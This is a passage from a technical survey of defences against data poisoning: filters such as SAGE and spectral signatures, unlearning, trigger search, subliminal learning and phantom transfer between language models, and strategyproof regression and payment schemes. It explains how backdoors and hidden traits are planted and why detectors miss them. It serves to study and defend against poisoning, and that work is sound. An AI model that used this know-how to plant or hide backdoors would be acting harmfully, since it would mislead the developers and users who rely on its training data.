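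Most filtering of web data is meant to improve quality, not security. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the steps behind several large image collections. LAION-5B began with 20 to 30 billion web addresses and captions. Downloading the images and removing duplicates and broken files left 12 to 15 billion pairs, and a filter that compares each image with its caption reduced these to 5.85 billion. For DINOv2, an image model, developers started with 1.2 billion web images, removed near-copies, which made up 10 to 20%, and then kept 142 million images that resembled those in curated collections such as ImageNet.

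These steps catch some crude poison. Deduplication stops an attacker from repeating one example thousands of times, and the caption filter rejects many images with false captions. But clean-label poison images match their captions, and an attacker can make them by slightly altering the kind of picture the developer wants.

### Comparing data with a few verified examples

A developer who can inspect some examples closely can use them to judge the rest. These defences often need between 100 and 10,000 examples known to be clean, which are hard to get. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had small alterations and correct labels. It also cites evidence that five such defences fail when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set is poisoned.

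Their own method, SAGE, needs only 22 verified images, but two must be known poison. The other 20 are clean, two from each class in CIFAR-10. A network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a list of features. SAGE then scores each training image by taking a weighted average over the verified images, counting poison as 1 and clean images as 0. The verified images with the most similar features get the most weight. SAGE deletes any training image that scores 0.5 or higher.

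Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%), using three clean-label attacks at three strengths each. On average, SAGE found 480 to 500 of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, and deleted about 270 to 510 clean ones (roughly 0.5% to 1% of the data). The table shows results for the Witches' Brew attack when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Each success rate comes from 20 attacks.

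| Defence | Poisoned images found (of 500) | Clean images deleted | Successful attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 | 40% | 89.5% |

Deep k-NN deletes an image if its label differs from the most common label among the images with the most similar features. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and here it deleted the bottom 1,000. EPIC drops images during training.

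The last two columns are less reliable than the counts of deleted images, because the runs with and without a defence may have differed in some way besides the defence. Deep k-NN deleted only 225 images in total, which should barely affect accuracy, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. Another difference between the runs could also explain part of the drop in successful attacks.

SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks, also with 1% poison, cutting their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. A defence called FLARE cut them to 5–10%, but the networks trained on its cleaned data were only 46–55% accurate.

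SAGE also depends heavily on its verified examples. A defender must already have discovered the attack to have two confirmed poisoned images. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of evenly from each class, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed a detector that needs no verified examples. Like the filter algorithm from robust statistics, it looks for a group of points that inflates the variance in one direction:

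1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, take the features that a late layer of the network computes for every image with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker may have inserted.
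6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method fails on raw pixels because a small mark hardly stands out among the ordinary differences between photographs. But the network can only predict the false label from the mark, so its later layers amplify the mark.

Suppose a share η of the images in a class are poisoned, and their average features lie a distance Δ from the average for clean images. As with the forged medical records, this gap inflates the variance along the line between the two averages. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues proved that the detector can separate them almost completely when

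Δ² ≥ 6σ²/η.

The averages must be 7.7 standard deviations apart when η is 10%, and 24.5 when η is 1%. Small amounts of poison are therefore harder to find, though they may be enough to plant a backdoor.

In the original tests, the attacker added 250 or 500 images, each with a small mark and a false label, to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean images per class. In the main examples, the trained network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of test images with the mark. One round of deletion usually removed all but a few of the poisoned images, though in one case 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the attacker's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

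The method can delete a lot of clean data. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so step 5 applies to all ten. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images would delete 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of these would be clean, which is 14% of the dataset.

Later tests were less favourable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on eight backdoors, with 1.5% to 10% of the training set poisoned. For five of them, the retrained network classified 72–86% of marked images correctly. For the other three, it classified only 13–31% correctly, compared with about 85% of ordinary images. Han and colleagues' 2026 tests included SPECTRE, a refinement that uses robust estimates of each class's average and spread. It cut the success rate of one backdoor attack from 91% to 12%, but the other three attacks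 still succeeded 56–90% of the time. Researchers have also built attacks whose poisoned images have much the same features as clean ones. Spectral signatures found no poison in most tests of one such attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models of program code. Every backdoor tested worked 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

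### Reducing the influence of suspicious examples during training

A developer can also give suspicious examples less weight as training proceeds, usually identifying them by their losses or gradients. High losses can reveal isolated false labels, but they often don't reveal a backdoor, because the network learns it easily.

EPIC groups training examples with similar gradients and drops those isolated from the rest. Against two attacks on a network with fixed features, it found 374 to 481 of the 500 poisoned images while dropping about 18% of the training set. Against Witches' Brew, which attacks a network trained from scratch, it dropped about 40% of the data and found only about 60 poisoned images.

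Inverse self-paced learning, a method by Jin and others, did much better in Khaddaj and colleagues' backdoor tests. It assumes that training on poisoned examples does not make a network more accurate on clean ones. With this method, networks classified 82–86% of marked images correctly for seven of the eight backdoors and 71% for the eighth. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

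### Repairing a trained network

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer who discovers an attack late may prefer to repair the model. According to Li and colleagues, defences at this stage typically need access to the network's internals and a small set of clean data.

One method is to search for the trigger. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign images from other classes to that class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class while the others need large changes, the patch is probably a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version of this search, uses 1,000 clean examples. It can miss a trigger that is large but looks natural.

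A defender can also remove a backdoor without finding it. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, such as those that responded only to the sticker in Gu and colleagues' traffic sign network. It then trains the network further on clean examples. Further training alone is less reliable than the two steps together.

Unlearning requires a list of the examples to forget. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term should apply only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without those examples. Most methods approximate retraining with much less computation, for instance by adjusting the model to do worse on the listed examples.

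Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods in *MUBox*. In one test, they added a small patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of the training set, gave them all the same label, and provided each method with the complete list of poisoned images. All but five methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. One of the five produced a network that assigned every image to the attacker's class. False labels without a trigger were harder to unlearn. Some methods restored accuracy on test images but left the network still assigning the false labels to the poisoned images, while others removed this effect only by lowering overall accuracy.

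Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, reached a more negative conclusion, partly because they used subtler poison, including Witches' Brew. They tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models, again with a complete list, and no method could undo every type of attack. They also devised a test for traces that do no visible harm. It adds random noise to some training images and keeps a copy of the noise. If unlearning has removed those images' influence, the model's gradients should not correlate with the noise. They concluded that current methods offer little benefit over retraining.

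A model may stop showing an unwanted behaviour without forgetting what caused it. Yoon and colleagues cite language models that stopped giving supposedly forgotten information, but gave it again after a little further training or just compression of the weights.

A real defender is also unlikely to have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining without the listed examples then fails, because the remaining poison restores the trigger. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that if an attacker inserted 500 documents into a language model's training text and the developer found only half, the other 250 could still plant the backdoor. Schoepf and Foster's method, which is designed to remove a trigger using a partial list, reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for the method it is based on.

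*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* finds poisoned training examples by starting from a test image that the attack causes the network to misclassify. It estimates how much each training example influenced that prediction, then transforms the test image and estimates the influence again. The transformation sharply reduces the influence of poisoned examples, but does not consistently do so for clean ones. Retraining without the examples identified this way removed the poison in tests of three image attacks.

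### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can find every backdoor without assumptions. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other animals and objects as cats if they had a hat on. The dataset alone doesn't show whether an attacker added the hats or cats in hats are simply common. A backdoor can even arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture contains.

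Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and an attack that violates it may succeed.

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples have unusual features | Spectral signatures | The attacker makes their features resemble clean ones |
| The trigger is small | Trigger search | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Inverse self-paced learning | The poisoned examples have correct labels and are useful for learning |
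| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Partition and vote | The task depends on features that few examples have |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on examples with a feature when k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then used the results to score every training image and deleted the top 10%, or 20% in one test. Networks trained on the rest classified 83–85% of marked images correctly for all eight backdoors, though accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two to three points.

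The assumption initially failed for one backdoor. Samples of half the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by using smaller samples, but they diagnosed the problem using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not have.

Their argument rules out a universal detector, but a detector can still work against most real attacks if its assumptions usually hold. Developers may also not need to know whether a feature was planted. A classifier that mistakes anything near a tennis ball for a tennis ball has a fault worth fixing either way. Voting and pruning can also stop a backdoor without distinguishing it from a natural feature.

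Attackers who control the training process, and not just some of the data, can hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that they can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor.

### Traits passed on through generated data

Developers often train language models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that such text can pass on traits it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the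 same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs and asked it about its favourite animal. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to as much as 50%, and to 98% when they changed the standing instructions that the student saw in training and testing.

No content filter could have found a reference to wolves in those numbers. One explanation for the transfer is that the student starts out almost identical to the teacher, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other traits. The signal comes mainly from the few places where teachers with different traits would generate different tokens. For two traits, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference between biased and neutral models.

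Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. They could not produce it in a Llama 3.1 model.

Other experiments suggest the effect is more general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) did pass a preference for tigers to a Llama 3.1 model, using paraphrased text instead of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points when the text contradicted that preference.

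Subliminal learning works most reliably when the teacher and student are the same model, which makes it less useful to an outside attacker. In 2026, Draganov and others reported a related effect, phantom transfer, in which biases pass between different families of models through ordinary, concise answers. Jürß and Liò (2026) note in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that none of the filters Draganov and others tested could reliably remove the bias, even when the defender knew what it was.

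Jürß and Liò found that the bias can still be visible in the dataset as a whole. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the list for a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the 20 terms closest to this average. When they had a clean copy of the teacher, a term related to the bias was among the 20 for 97% of the datasets, with a false alarm rate of 7%. When they didn't know which model was the teacher, these figures were 57% and 11%. The conditions favoured the defender because every answer in a dataset came from the biased teacher, and an attacker who controlled only a small part of the data would leave a weaker signal.

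Developers can also try to block a trait during training without identifying it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called liminal training suppresses hidden traits while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. Paraphrasing the data often left the trait in place, and freezing some of the model's layers only partly reduced it.

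Provenance records may be more useful here than content filters. If the developer knows which model generated the data, *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A teacher model's preference for wolves is much easier to detect in its answers about animals than in the numbers it generates as training data.

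## Learning rules that make honest labels the best choice

Strategyproof learning rules give data suppliers no reason to lie, whereas filters, votes and unlearning deal with false data after someone has supplied it. Strategyproof rules usually lose some accuracy as a result, and much of the research measures how much they have to lose.

In the game that Dekel and colleagues set up, the inputs are public, and each supplier reports labels for its own inputs. Each supplier wants the fitted rule to have a low average loss on its true labels, which only it knows, and the designer wants the average of these losses across suppliers to be low. In Zara's case, the input might be a shop and a coat, and the label might be the number of coats the manager expects to sell. The guarantees below apply if the manager wants the forecast to match this number. They don't cover a manager who always wants more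 stock than she can sell, or an attacker who wants the forecast to fail.

### Why the median deters exaggeration

Suppose three managers expect to sell 0, 2 and 10 coats, and the warehouse will send every shop the same number. Minimizing squared loss gives the mean, which is 4, and the third manager can raise it to 10 by reporting 28. Minimizing absolute loss gives the median, which is 2. The third manager can't raise the median, because any report of 2 or more leaves it at 2 and any lower report reduces it.

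Under squared loss, a label pulls the fit towards itself with a force proportional to its distance from the fit, so exaggerating the label strengthens its pull. Under absolute loss, all labels pull equally hard, and only which side of the fit they are on matters. A manager whose true label lies above the fit therefore can't pull it up any harder by reporting a higher one.

Dekel and colleagues proved that when each supplier has one example, ERM with absolute loss is group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport so that a member gains and none loses. The theorem holds for any convex class of rules, such as the class of linear rules. A convex class contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

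The proof starts with a coalition whose lies change the fitted rule from f to g and leave no liar worse off. It is enough to consider liars who report exactly the prediction that g gives them. A small step from f towards g then brings each liar's prediction closer to the true label and to the false one by the same amount, so it changes the total loss on the honest labels and on the false labels equally. Since f has the lowest loss on the honest labels, the step can't reduce either total. With a convex loss, this means g fits the false labels no better than f does. The two rules therefore tie, and with a fixed way of breaking ties the learner still picks f, so the lie has no effect.

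The choice of tie-break affects whether someone can gain by misreporting. If the true values are 2 and 0, every number from 0 to 2 has the same total absolute loss. Statisticians usually take the midpoint, 1, but for two numbers this is the mean, so the first person could move it to 2 by reporting 4. Dekel and colleagues instead pick the tied rule that is smallest by a fixed measure of size, which gives 0 here whether the first person reports 2 or 4.

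Squared loss can reward lying because it is convex and its slope grows without limit. Under any such loss, a supplier who is unsatisfied with the prediction can push it past the true label by reporting an extreme enough label. The prediction changes continuously with the report, so some label between the true one and the extreme one makes the prediction exactly right. Dekel and colleagues proved that if the model class can't fit every possible set of labels perfectly, such a loss gives some supplier a reason to lie for at least one set of true labels.

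Losses that grow more slowly than the distance can fail in the opposite way, by rewarding a supplier for understating the truth. With the square root of the distance as the loss and true values of 1, 2, 4 and 6, the best single number is 2. If the fourth supplier matches the third by reporting 4 instead of 6, the best number becomes 4, which is closer to that supplier's true value of 6.

### Other strategyproof regressions

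Chen and colleagues showed that absolute-loss regression stays group strategyproof even if the designer gives some examples more weight than others, as long as the weights depend only on the public inputs. The designer can also add a convex penalty for complicated rules, a common protection against overfitting, without losing this property.

Statisticians developed another method, the resistant line, to limit the influence of outliers. It splits the examples into a left and a right group by their inputs, sometimes leaving out a middle group. It then draws the line for which the median error in each group is zero. In 2004, Perote and Perote-Peña published a proof that a wider family of median-based lines was strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found a mistake in it. In one of their counterexamples, a supplier whose true value is 3 gets a prediction of 1 by reporting honestly, but a closer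 prediction of 1.8 by reporting 1.8. Chen and colleagues also identified conditions under which the lines are group strategyproof and extended the method to more than one input. With several inputs, nobody knows whether the designer can always form suitable groups that each contain a substantial share of the examples.

A rule that prevents any one supplier from gaining by lying can still let a group gain by lying together. Suppose two suppliers each report one value, and the learner fits a line whose prediction for each supplier is the value the other reported. Neither supplier can affect its own prediction, so neither can gain by lying alone. But if each reports the other's true value, both get perfect predictions.

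In every strategyproof regression, once the other suppliers' reports are fixed, each supplier has an interval that doesn't depend on its own report. If the report falls inside the interval, the prediction equals the report. Otherwise, the prediction is the nearer end. In the coat example, the third manager's interval runs from 0 to 2, so reports of 10 and 28 both give a prediction of 2.

### Suppliers with many labels

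A supplier with several labels can gain by lying even under absolute loss. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one supplier has labels 1, 1 and 0, another has 0, 0 and 1, and the learner must fit a single number to all six labels. They are evenly split, and the tie-break gives 0, which is wrong for two of the first supplier's three labels. If the first supplier reports its 0 as a 1, the fit becomes 1, which is wrong for only one of its true labels.

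Dekel and colleagues removed this temptation with a method called project-and-fit:

1. Find the rule that best fits each supplier's labels on their own.
2. Replace the supplier's labels with that rule's predictions.
3. Run ERM with absolute loss on all the new labels.

The first two steps already do what the supplier's lie would have achieved. The method is group strategyproof when the learner fits a single number or a line through the origin with one input. Its total absolute loss is at most three times the lowest possible.

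The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose 101 suppliers have 101 labels each. Of these suppliers, 51 have 51 ones and 50 zeros, and the other 50 have only zeros. Project-and-fit turns all the labels of the first 51 suppliers into ones and returns 1, which is wrong for 7,600 of the original labels. Returning 0 would be wrong for only 2,601. In the same way, a party can win most of a country's districts with little more than a quarter of the votes.

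No deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a factor below three. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) proves this for yes-or-no labels, where the proof is simplest. In the proof, the learner must label every input positive or every input negative, and two suppliers each provide 101 labels.

| Case | First supplier's true labels | Second supplier's true labels |
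|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 positive | 50 positive, 51 negative |
| 2 | 101 positive | 101 negative |
| 3 | 51 positive, 50 negative | 101 negative |

The second supplier prefers "negative" in cases 1 and 2, and can make either case look like the other. If the learner answered differently in the two cases, the supplier would lie to get "negative", so the answers must match. The first supplier prefers "positive" in cases 2 and 3, so the answers there must match as well. Always answering "positive" produces 151 errors in case 3, compared with 51 for "negative". Always answering "negative" does equally badly in case 1. As the number of labels grows, the ratio between the two error counts approaches three.

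Project-and-fit stops being strategyproof when the learner can choose both the slope and the height of a line. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that, for linear rules with two or more coefficients, every strategyproof method that can return any of the rules is a dictatorship, which follows one supplier's labels and ignores the rest. A dictatorship's loss can exceed the minimum by any factor. Payments can make honest labels the best choice for any class of rules and any loss function, but many systems can't use them.

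A designer with some outside information can do better than a factor of three. Zara's warehouse, for example, might have its own rough estimate of demand. Balkanski and Zhu modified project-and-fit for single numbers by adding copies of the estimate to the new labels before the last step. For any γ between 0 and 2, the loss is at most 1 + γ times the minimum if the estimate is exactly right, and at most 1 + 4/γ times the minimum however wrong it is. When γ is 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and 9, and the learner adds 60 copies for every 100 labels. No deterministic strategyproof method offers a better trade-off.

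Suppliers care about new cases as well as the ones in the training set. If the training set represents each supplier's interests to within a small error, a strategyproof method still prevents any supplier from gaining more than a small amount by lying. Dekel and colleagues showed that ensuring this for all n suppliers requires little extra data, because the extra amount grows only with the logarithm of n.

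### The cost in squared error

Analysts usually judge a regression by its squared error, which absolute-loss regression doesn't minimise. If 51 suppliers have a true value of 0 and 50 have a true value of 1, predicting the median, 0, gives a total squared error of 50. Predicting the mean, 0.495, gives 25.2, so using the median to encourage honest labels nearly doubles the error.

For linear regression with one example per supplier, Chen and colleagues proved in 2018 that no strategyproof method can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares on honest labels. The best guarantee they had was n times that error, where n is the number of suppliers. With 1,000 suppliers, the best possible guarantee could therefore have been anywhere from 2 to 1,000 times the least-squares error.

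In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found the exact answer, d + 1, where d is now the number of coefficients. A forecast with five coefficients can therefore keep its squared error within six times the minimum, whether it uses data from 100 shops or 100,000.

Their method is absolute-loss regression with carefully chosen weights. The leverage τ of an example is the amount by which its least-squares prediction changes when its label changes by 1. Examples with unusual inputs tend to have high leverage, because few others hold the line in place there. The method minimises the sum over all examples of

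√τ × |label − prediction|.

Leverages depend only on the public inputs, so the method is group strategyproof by the result of Chen and colleagues. When the learner fits a single number, every leverage is 1/n, so the weights are equal and the method returns the median.

The accuracy proof treats the errors on all n labels as one vector, whose squared length is the total squared error. Let r be this vector for least squares and s for the weighted method, and let W be the weighted sum of absolute errors. The proof splits s into two perpendicular parts, only one of which depends on the coefficients.

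1. The unalterable part is the same for every linear rule, so it is no longer than r.
2. The alterable part is no longer than W(s), because an error on one label adds at most √τ times its size to that part.
3. W(s) is at most W(r), because the method picks the rule with the smallest W.
4. W(r) is at most √d times the length of r. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the leverages add up to d.

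By Pythagoras, the squared length of s is at most d + 1 times the squared length of r. If some linear rule fits the honest labels perfectly, the method finds it.

An example with ten suppliers and nine coefficients shows how this much error can arise. Suppose the inputs force the ten predictions to add up to zero, but the true labels add up to 10. Least squares misses every label by 1, for a total squared error of 10. A rule that fits nine labels exactly must miss the tenth by 10, for a total of 100. Least squares can spread the error evenly because every label affects its fit, but this also lets every supplier manipulate it. Huang and colleagues proved that, for inputs like these, no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a factor below d + 1.

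The researchers proposed weights that reflect how strongly the model can move each prediction, and OpenAI's GPT models derived the d + 1 guarantee.

### When a lottery helps

A learner can also choose among rules at random. If every rule is strategyproof on its own, the worst-case factor is still d + 1. Huang and colleagues found that random choice can lower this factor if honesty only has to be the best choice on average, but the result then depends on how much suppliers mind errors of different sizes.

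With true values of 2 and 0, suppose the learner returns the mean half the time and a randomly chosen report the other half. If the first person is honest, the expected distance from 2 is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = 1.

Reporting 4 makes the mean exactly right, but there is now a 25% chance that the learner returns 4 itself. The expected distance is

½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1,

so the lie gains nothing. The expected squared error is 1.5 times that of least squares on honest reports, compared with twice for the median.

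When the model has more coefficients, Huang and colleagues' lottery picks about half as many suppliers as there are coefficients, favouring groups with varied inputs. Among the models that fit those suppliers' labels exactly, it chooses the one with the lowest squared error across all suppliers. The resulting factor stays below two.

| Coefficients | Best factor without a lottery | Best factor with a lottery, if suppliers mind the distance |
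|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

This doesn't work for suppliers who judge predictions by squared distance, and so dislike large errors much more than small ones. In the two-person example, such a supplier could cut the expected squared error from 1.5 to 1.33 by reporting 2.67. Huang and colleagues proved that no lottery can improve on d + 1 when suppliers judge predictions by squared error, as the designer does, but that some lottery can for every other positive power of the distance. A designer who wants the lower factors in the table therefore has to know how suppliers weigh errors, while the method without a lottery works for any supplier who prefers predictions closer to the truth.

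### Yes-or-no labels

Strategyproof classification is harder, because there may be no rule halfway between two others. Meir and colleagues got good results by assuming that all suppliers care about the same inputs and disagree only about the labels. In their example, managers label each of the last 1,000 all-staff messages as work or spam. The head of research thinks about 90% of the sales team's messages are useless and may mark all the team's messages as spam. Expecting this, the head of sales may mark them all as work.

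If there are only two possible rules, the best factor is three without a lottery, by the argument above, and two with a lottery. The lottery groups suppliers by the rule they prefer and counts the labels in each group. It then picks a rule with probability proportional to the square of its group's count. In case 3 of the table, the two groups have the same number of labels, so each rule has an even chance of being picked. The lottery makes 101 errors on average, about twice the minimum of 51. If the counts are not squared, the factor can rise back to nearly three.

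With more than two rules to choose from, the worst-case factor for a method without a lottery grows at least in proportion to the number of suppliers. But the factor stays below three if the learner picks a supplier at random and returns the rule that best fits that supplier's labels. No supplier can gain by lying, because the chosen one gets the best possible rule by being honest and the others have no influence.

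The factor of three follows from counting disagreements. Suppose the best overall rule disagrees with supplier i on a messages and with supplier j on b messages. The rule that i likes best disagrees with i on at most a messages, so it disagrees with the best overall rule on at most 2a and with j on at most 2a + b. Averaging over all pairs of suppliers gives a bound of about three times the best overall rule's average disagreement. The exact factor for n equally important suppliers is 3 − 2/n, and it falls to 2 − 2/n if some rule fits each supplier's labels perfectly.

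*Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* proves that the first of these factors can't be improved. It uses a result from voting theory to show that, in the hardest cases, every strategyproof method must pick a dictator at random. A company might reasonably object to a filter that depends on one randomly chosen manager, even if its expected error is within the bound. Outside information rarely helps. Balkanski and Zhu showed that, with three or more possible labellings, if any lottery uses advice to get its factor below three, wrong advice can make that factor grow with the number of suppliers.

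### When people manipulate ordinary regression

Most organisations use least squares or a similar method, and their suppliers can respond to each other's lies. Hossain and Shah studied what happens when they do. If reports have no limits, the three managers with true values of 0, 2 and 10 never settle, because anyone who dislikes the mean can always move it with a more extreme report. If the company accepts only reports from 0 to 10, the third manager reports 10 and the other two report 0, which gives a mean of 3.33. The first two would like a lower mean and the third a higher one, but their reports are already at the limits, so none of them can improve the result by changing only their own report. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

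Hossain and Shah proved that an equilibrium always exists for a broad family of regressions, including least squares and its common variants that penalize large coefficients. All equilibria give the same predictions, and some strategyproof method would produce those predictions from honest labels. For the mean, this method pools the true labels with evenly spaced fixed values and takes the median. With three managers, the fixed values are 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. The median of these and the managers' true values of 0, 2 and 10 is 3.33, as in the equilibrium. The company could therefore get the same forecast without anyone lying.

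However, that forecast may be poor. Suppose 99 suppliers have a true value of 1, one has 0.99, and reports must lie between 0 and 1. The last supplier can report 0 and bring the mean down to 0.99. The total squared error is then 100 times what it would be if everyone were honest. Economists call this ratio the price of anarchy, and it can grow with the number of suppliers. It is large here because honest labels fit almost perfectly, although the manipulated forecast is off by only 0.01 for each of the other 99 suppliers.

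When the learner fits a line instead of a single number, the ratio has no upper limit for many of these regressions. In the worst case, least squares with manipulated labels therefore does far worse than a strategyproof method, which has a factor of d + 1. But the worst case is a poor guide to typical data, and least squares would be the better choice if few suppliers lied.

### A laboratory test

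In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) tested whether people lie less when lying can't help them. They recruited 96 students in Valencia and divided them into groups of eight for 48 rounds. In each round, every student had a publicly known income between 2 and 16 and a private "contribution", equal to the income plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The students reported their contributions, and a computer fitted a line to the reports. Each student earned 5 units minus the distance between the line's prediction and their true contribution, with a minimum of zero. The computer used least squares for half the students and the resistant line, which is strategyproof, for the other half.

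| | Least squares | Resistant line | Value without errors or lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Average slope of the fitted line | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Average height of the line at zero income | 1.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Average earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 | 5 |

Students misreported about twice as much under least squares as under the resistant line, and the difference held at every income level. It was largest for students with the highest income, who misreported by 4.23 under least squares and 1.48 under the resistant line. Least squares would have been expected to predict more accurately if everyone had been honest. In practice, the resistant line predicted more accurately, because the benefit of more honest reports outweighed its less efficient use of the data.

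The experiment had only six independent groups for each method, though the differences in misreporting and earnings were statistically significant. The instructions for least squares may also have encouraged lying, because they included worked examples of profitable lies. In one, a student with a true contribution of 10 reported 2.3 and raised the payoff from 0.7 to 3.9.

The students who faced the resistant line still misreported by 1.32 on average, although no lie could improve their predictions. The amount stayed roughly the same throughout the 48 rounds, so they didn't learn with practice that honesty was their best choice. Perote and colleagues had expected some misreporting because they thought many students wouldn't recognise this. A designer may therefore have to choose a rule under which lying doesn't help and also explain convincingly why it doesn't.

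## Payments, peer scoring and honest human feedback

Strategyproof methods usually give up some accuracy without payments. With payments, the designer can choose the most accurate prediction rule and charge each supplier for the losses its report causes the others. Dekel and colleagues did this for regression with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, a standard tool from economics. Their method works for any loss function and any class of prediction rules, as long as the learner can find the best fit exactly.

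### Charging suppliers for the losses they cause

The three managers expect to sell 0, 2 and 10 coats, and we assume that each unit of squared error costs a manager €1. The company uses the mean of their reports as its forecast. Each manager pays the total loss of the other two, minus an amount that doesn't depend on the manager's own report. A common choice for that amount is the loss the other two would have had without this manager. The table shows the result when everyone reports honestly, which makes the forecast 4.

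| Manager's true value | Others' loss with this manager | Others' loss without | Payment | Own loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 32 | €8 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | €2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | €18 | 36 | 54 |

The third manager can still raise the forecast to 10 by reporting 28, but she would then pay €162. A smaller lie doesn't help either. If she reports 13, the forecast is 5 and her total cost is 57. For any forecast x, her total cost is

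(10 − x)² + (0 − x)² + (2 − x)² − 2,

which is the loss of all three managers minus a constant. The mean of the honest reports already minimises it, so her interests now match the group's.

As with other strategyproof methods, a large enough training set ensures that a supplier who lies can gain at most a small amount ε on new cases. With VCG payments, the average loss is also within ε of the lowest possible. Dekel and colleagues showed that, for this to hold with probability 1 − δ, each of n suppliers must label on the order of log(n/δ)/ε² examples.

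VCG payments don't stop suppliers from colluding. If the first and third managers both report 5, the forecast stays at 4, but their payments fall from €8 and €18 to €0.50 each, because each appears to do the other little harm. Colluders can also change the forecast. If the second and third managers report 5 and 8, the forecast rises to 4.33, the second manager's total cost falls from 6 to 5.67, and the third's falls from 54 to 38.83. One person with two accounts could do the same.

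The company also has to know how much money accuracy is worth to each manager. Dekel and colleagues add that collecting payments from internet users, or sending them money, may be completely infeasible.

### Paying for careful work

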